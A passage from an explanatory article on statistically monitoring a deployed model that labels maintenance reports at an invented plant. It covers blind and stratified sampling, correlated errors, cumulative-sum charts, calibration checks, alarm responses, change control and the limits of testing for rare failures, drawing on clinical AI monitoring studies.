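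At the invented plant, the model automates about 450 of the 750 reports that arrive each month. In most months, chance alone moves this number by up to about 27 in either direction, so a month with 500 is worth investigating. But if the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 3%, the plant gets nine more wrong labels a month, and the number of automated reports may not change.

Checking a model's output with other software can help with single cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an "ensemble" monitor, which uses several models to estimate how uncertain a radiology model's output is and warns clinicians when confidence is low. This kind of monitor would be less useful for an error that all the models have learned from similar data.

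### What 270 blind checks can find

If 1% of the model's labels are wrong, the blind sample should contain an average of 2.7 errors a year, rising to 8.1 if the error rate reaches 3%. If the team treats seven or more errors in a year as an alarm, it would get a false alarm in about 2% of years at the old rate and notice the rise in about 70% of years at the new one. Screeners make mistakes too, so a second person should confirm each apparent error before the team counts it.

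Dangerous errors are harder to find because they are rarer. If 0.1% of automated reports contain one, the plant has about five a year. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁷⁰ ≈ 24%

In three years out of four, the sample would therefore contain no errors, and the team could easily take this as a sign that the model was working well. Screeners would have to check about 3,000 reports a year to have a 95% chance of finding one error, which is more than half of the reports the model was supposed to save them from checking.

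The team can find many more dangerous errors with the same 270 checks if it knows roughly where they are. For example, if 600 of the automated reports concern equipment that the plant needs in an emergency, and those reports contain 80% of the dangerous errors, the team could check 150 of them and 120 of the other 4,800. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*.

| | Same rate for every report | More checks on emergency equipment |
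|---|---|---|
| Checks on emergency equipment | 30 of 600 | 150 of 600 |
| Checks on everything else | 240 of 4,800 | 120 of 4,800 |
| Chance of finding a dangerous error in a year | 24% | 67% |

If the team is wrong and dangerous errors are spread evenly over all the reports, it loses nothing, since the chance of detection is again 24%. But the chance falls to about 13% if all the errors are in the group the team checks less, so the lighter rate should never be zero.

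Uneven sampling also makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. Each check on emergency equipment now represents four reports and each of the others represents 40, so the team has to weight them accordingly. At a true error rate of 1%, the typical error in the estimate grows from 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to nearly triple the chance of finding a dangerous error.

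### Errors that come in groups

These calculations assume that errors are independent. But a model that misjudges an oil leak on one pump will probably misjudge the same kind of leak on a similar pump, because it applies the same learned weights to nearly the same words.

Suppose the team checks 200 automated reports about one make of pump. Overall, 1% of labels are wrong, and the correlation between errors in the group, written ρ, is 0.05. Even this small correlation means that once the team finds one wrong label, the chance that any other label in the group is wrong rises from 1% to about 6%.

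The *design effect* measures how much information the team loses in this way. For *m* decisions in a group, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.05 ≈ 11

Dividing 200 by 11 gives about 18, so the 200 checks are as informative as about 18 independent ones. If all 200 labels are right, a team that assumed the checks were independent would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for this make of pump is below 1.5%. With the equivalent of 18 independent checks, that limit is about 15%.

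Spreading the checks across more groups provides more information. Twenty groups of ten reports, with the same correlation, are equivalent to about 138 independent checks. A plant that finds three errors a year can't estimate the correlation ρ well, so it is safer to repeat the calculation with several values. The 200 pump reports are equivalent to 67 independent checks if the correlation is 0.01, but only five if it is 0.2.

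Grouping has one advantage. Once someone has found a wrong label, the reports most like it are the best place to look for more.

### What happens to the equipment later

A blind check would probably miss the model's error on the oil leak described earlier, the third from the same bearing that year. A screener who sees only the technician's report would probably also choose "not significant", so the team would record the model's label as correct.

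A person can spot the error only by connecting the report with the pump's history. Software can do most of this by listing every report that was automatically labeled "not significant" and whose equipment failed a test or needed another repair within, say, two years. An engineer then reads each case and judges whether a different label would have changed the work. Some failures will be unrelated to the earlier report, because equipment wears out anyway.

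Repairs also change outcomes, much as early treatment does for sepsis. If a mechanic happens to notice and fix the worn shaft while replacing the gasket, the pump doesn't fail, so the wrong label never appears on the list.

The greatest drawback of relying on outcomes is the delay. If the model gets worse in July and the failures follow two years later, it will have labelled another 10,800 reports by then. Outcomes are therefore a poor warning of recent changes, but the team needs them to find errors that both the model and the screeners miss.

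### A chart that adds up small excesses

A year is a long time to wait for a count of errors, and a single month's count is too small to mean much. The *cumulative-sum chart*, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses from month to month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here x(t) is the number of errors in month t's sample, and S starts at zero. Each month the team subtracts k, an allowance for the errors it expects. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of months with few errors doesn't offset a later increase.

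Engineers usually set k halfway between the acceptable level and the level they want to detect quickly, according to Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. The plant checks 22 or 23 reports a month, so it expects 0.225 errors a month at an error rate of 1% and 0.675 at 3%. The halfway point is 0.45, rounded here to 0.5. The alarm limit h is 2.

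| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum, S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | **2.5** |

Suppose the error rate rose at the start of month 7. The alarm comes in month 11, even though no month had more than two errors and a busy manager would probably have dismissed each one.

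The alarm came early by luck. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection, and the averages below show by how much. They assume that errors are independent and that the sum is zero when the error rate rises.

| Alarm limit h | Average time to a false alarm, at a 1% error rate | Average delay after a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 189 months | 10.3 months |
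| 3 | 832 months | 15.4 months |

With h at 2, the model would put about 140 wrong labels into the records during the average delay, 93 more than at the old rate. A limit of 1 would nearly halve the delay but produce a false alarm every three years, which many plants would probably accept. If errors come in groups, all three limits will produce false alarms more often than the rates in the table.

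A rule based on each month's errors alone would be slower. If three or more errors in one month triggered the alarm, the rise would go unnoticed for 32 months on average, about twice as long as with h at 3, and false alarms would be slightly more frequent. The cumulative-sum chart loses its advantage when the change is large. In a worked comparison in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it needs 38 measurements to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while an ordinary control chart needs 155. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is faster, at 2.0 measurements against 2.6. According to the chapter, engineers often run both.

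Franck and colleagues adapt the chart to test calibration by replacing x − k with a number that depends on the model's confidence. Let *e* be the stated probability that a label is wrong. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error, a wrong label adds ln(2/(1 + *e*)) to the sum and a correct label subtracts ln(1 + *e*). A wrong label with a stated 1% chance of error adds 0.68, and one with a stated 10% chance adds 0.60.

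In the simulations with one prediction at a time, the chart gave a false alarm after about 230 predictions on average and detected a doubling of the odds after 37. A plant should expect slower detection, because the simulated probabilities covered the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas a plant automates only reports whose labels are almost certain and so has few errors to count.

The work also shows why a safety team needs to check calibration before monitoring begins. Franck and colleagues compared an image classifier's stated probabilities with the true labels of 10,000 pictures of vehicles and animals. When the classifier stated a 96% chance that a picture showed a vehicle, the actual chance was about 60%, according to the curve they fitted.

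### Limits that people agree in advance

Charting small errors is useful only if somebody has to act on the results. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that test the claims in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough). For a driverless car, the main claim might be that it does not hit pedestrians, supported by a claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car keeps breaking the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault, and the company can find this out before anyone is hurt. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

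The invented plant could adopt these four, with limits that suit its size:

| Claim | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of labels are wrong | Cumulative sum above 2 | Check half of the automated reports for a month |
| New reports resemble those used in testing | More than 5% in a week name unknown equipment | Send those reports to screeners |
| Dangerous errors are very rare | One in the blind sample | Stop automating that kind of report and search for others |
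| "Not significant" reports do not precede failures | One failure of emergency equipment | Trace the label and similar reports |

The safety team has to set error limits before the first alarm. Otherwise, a manager who has promised savings from automation can easily explain away two errors in a month.

### Experience with deployed models

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of such charts. The researchers ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays at two UK National Health Service hospital trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

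For each kind of finding, the platform used a statistical model to predict from a patient's age and sex how likely the AI was to report it, so it did not need correct diagnoses. A cumulative-sum chart added up the differences between the AI's reports and these predictions, and raised an alarm if the odds of a report seemed to have doubled or halved. Such a chart detects that an AI product is reporting a finding more or less often than before, but somebody still has to find out whether the patients or the AI have changed.

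Four findings triggered alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues concede that some may be chance results, because they allowed each chart a false-alarm probability of about 5% and did not correct for running many charts. Assuming 20 findings, each charted in two directions for both products, about four of the 80 charts would give false alarms even if nothing had changed. A plant that charts four labels in 20 equipment groups would have the same problem. It could set higher limits or require a second sample before acting.

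The study's most useful lesson for a safety team may be an accidental one. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers collected the second trust's data too late, so nobody could make that trust's charts.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) instead charts sensitivity, the share of cancers the AI finds. It reports few false alarms and short delays, but it simulates some of the changes, and a hospital can chart sensitivity only once it knows which patients had cancer. Neither study shows that monitoring prevented harm. Showing that would take a long trial in live use.

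### After an alarm

The first job after an alarm is to find out whether the error rate has risen. At the invented plant, screeners check half of the next month's automated reports, or 225. They should find about two errors if the rate is still 1% and about seven if it is 3%. This check costs about $25,000, nearly as much as a normal year of sampling, so frequent false alarms would be expensive.

In the meantime, the team can narrow what the AI does, for example by raising the confidence threshold or returning all reports about emergency equipment to the screeners. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes software with such steps built in. Before a decision takes effect, the system assigns it to one of four levels: automatic, spot check, approval by a person, or hold. On 11 insurance appeals, Seck's system sent both of its wrong answers to a person, while two simpler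 systems each made five or six errors without flagging them. Seck's system made no unflagged errors, but with only 11 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 24%.

To find the cause, Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether someone has updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as the season differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of objects have appeared. If an update caused the errors, the plant can restore the earlier version. But if the errors began because the plant renamed a department, the earlier version will make the same mistakes, so the reports have to go back to people.

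Going back to manual screening is the safest choice, but it requires enough people. Screeners at this plant normally handle 300 reports a month, plus the blind sample. Without the model they would have to handle 750, so the plant needs a list of trained staff it can call on.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that requires specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended. DiMe, a digital medicine society, recommends a named steward for each model and a fixed sequence in which the organisation pauses the model, recalibrates it and, if that fails, retires it.

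None of this corrects the labels already in the records. The team has to go back to the *last verified date*, the latest date for which it has good evidence that the system was within its limits. In the example, the cumulative sum was last zero at the end of month 6. The model labelled about 2,250 reports over the next five months. At a 3% error rate, about 68 of those labels are wrong.

Re-screening all of them, except those the blind sample has already covered, would cost about $240,000. The team can start with the 250 or so that concern emergency equipment, those with repairs still outstanding, and those most like the errors it has found. For each wrong label, it then works through the list of downstream decisions. Besides correcting the label, someone may have to bring a repair forward, correct a trend chart, tell the inspectors and remove the wrong label from the training data.

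Starting the search at month 6 may also be too late. The sample for the first six months contained two errors in 135 checks. Even if the true error rate had already been 3%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer errors almost a quarter of the time. A careful team would extend the search back to the last proper test of the model, at least for emergency equipment.

### Changes to software, sensors and procedures

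Many increases in error begin with a planned change, so management of change can shorten the search for the cause. The change need not involve the model. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because a hospital has new instruments or protocols, which can make a clinical model less accurate. At the plant, more sensitive vibration sensors would lead technicians to report smaller vibrations, and a shorter report form would give the model less text to use. The change form should therefore include a question about whether any model uses the affected data.

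Before switching to a new version of the model, the plant can run the old and new versions on the same 500 recent reports. If they disagree on 15, screeners have only those 15 to read closely. This comparison shows what the update changes, but not the errors that both versions make.

After any relevant change, the team could double the blind sample for three months. It could also start the cumulative sum at half of h instead of zero, so that a failed change shows up sooner. In the textbook chapter's example, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to about 6.4. It shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 measurements to 430.

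Medical regulators have gone further than most in planning for updates. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to an AI device before making them. Researchers have paid less attention to the problem. Of 262 papers on testing AI agents, the paper counts only 14 on whether a system remains valid over time.

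### Failures too rare to count

A critic could still object that this can't rule out the worst errors. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 270 checks a year, the invented plant would need 111 years. Having screeners re-decide every automated report would still take more than five years, and a single update to the model in that time would call the earlier results into question.

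Bloomfield and Rushby make the same argument about software in general. If all that is known about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance of another failure-free run of the same length is only about even. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that software meets the commercial aircraft standard of one failure in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this by examining the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand learned models well enough for this approach.

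One approach is to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards. For example, a drone may fly under AI control as long as a conventional navigation system can override the AI at the edge of the permitted airspace. The operator then has to prove that the navigation system is reliable, which is feasible, but needs to prove very little about the AI. This method is weaker if the safeguard itself relies on AI to perceive the world, because wrong information from that AI can make the safeguard fail even when its own logic is correct.

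For silent errors, the reply holds only where some safeguard responds to the condition of the equipment, regardless of the label. For example, if the plant test-runs the pump with the leaking bearing every month, regardless of the reports, the test may reveal the damage. If such tests caught 90% of the roughly five faults a year that dangerous labels leave behind, about one fault would remain hidden every two years. That is a large improvement, and it does not depend on any estimate of the model's error rate.

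But the pump is itself a safeguard, because the plant needs it when the main pumps fail. A wrong label on its bearing therefore weakens the protection meant to limit the consequences of wrong labels. A second pump helps less if the same cause can disable both. If each pump is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as the same wrong label on the same kind of leak, both are unavailable about 0.1% of the time, or ten times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no feasible test can show that two systems fail independently, for the same reason that none can show that failures are very rare.

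A plant can preserve some independence by keeping pump test dates, relief valve test dates and maximum inspection intervals outside the model's control. This doesn't help where nobody tests or measures the equipment, as with the pipe elbow in Philadelphia. Nothing would limit the effect of a wrong label there until the metal gave way, so people should read every report about such equipment, however confident the model is.
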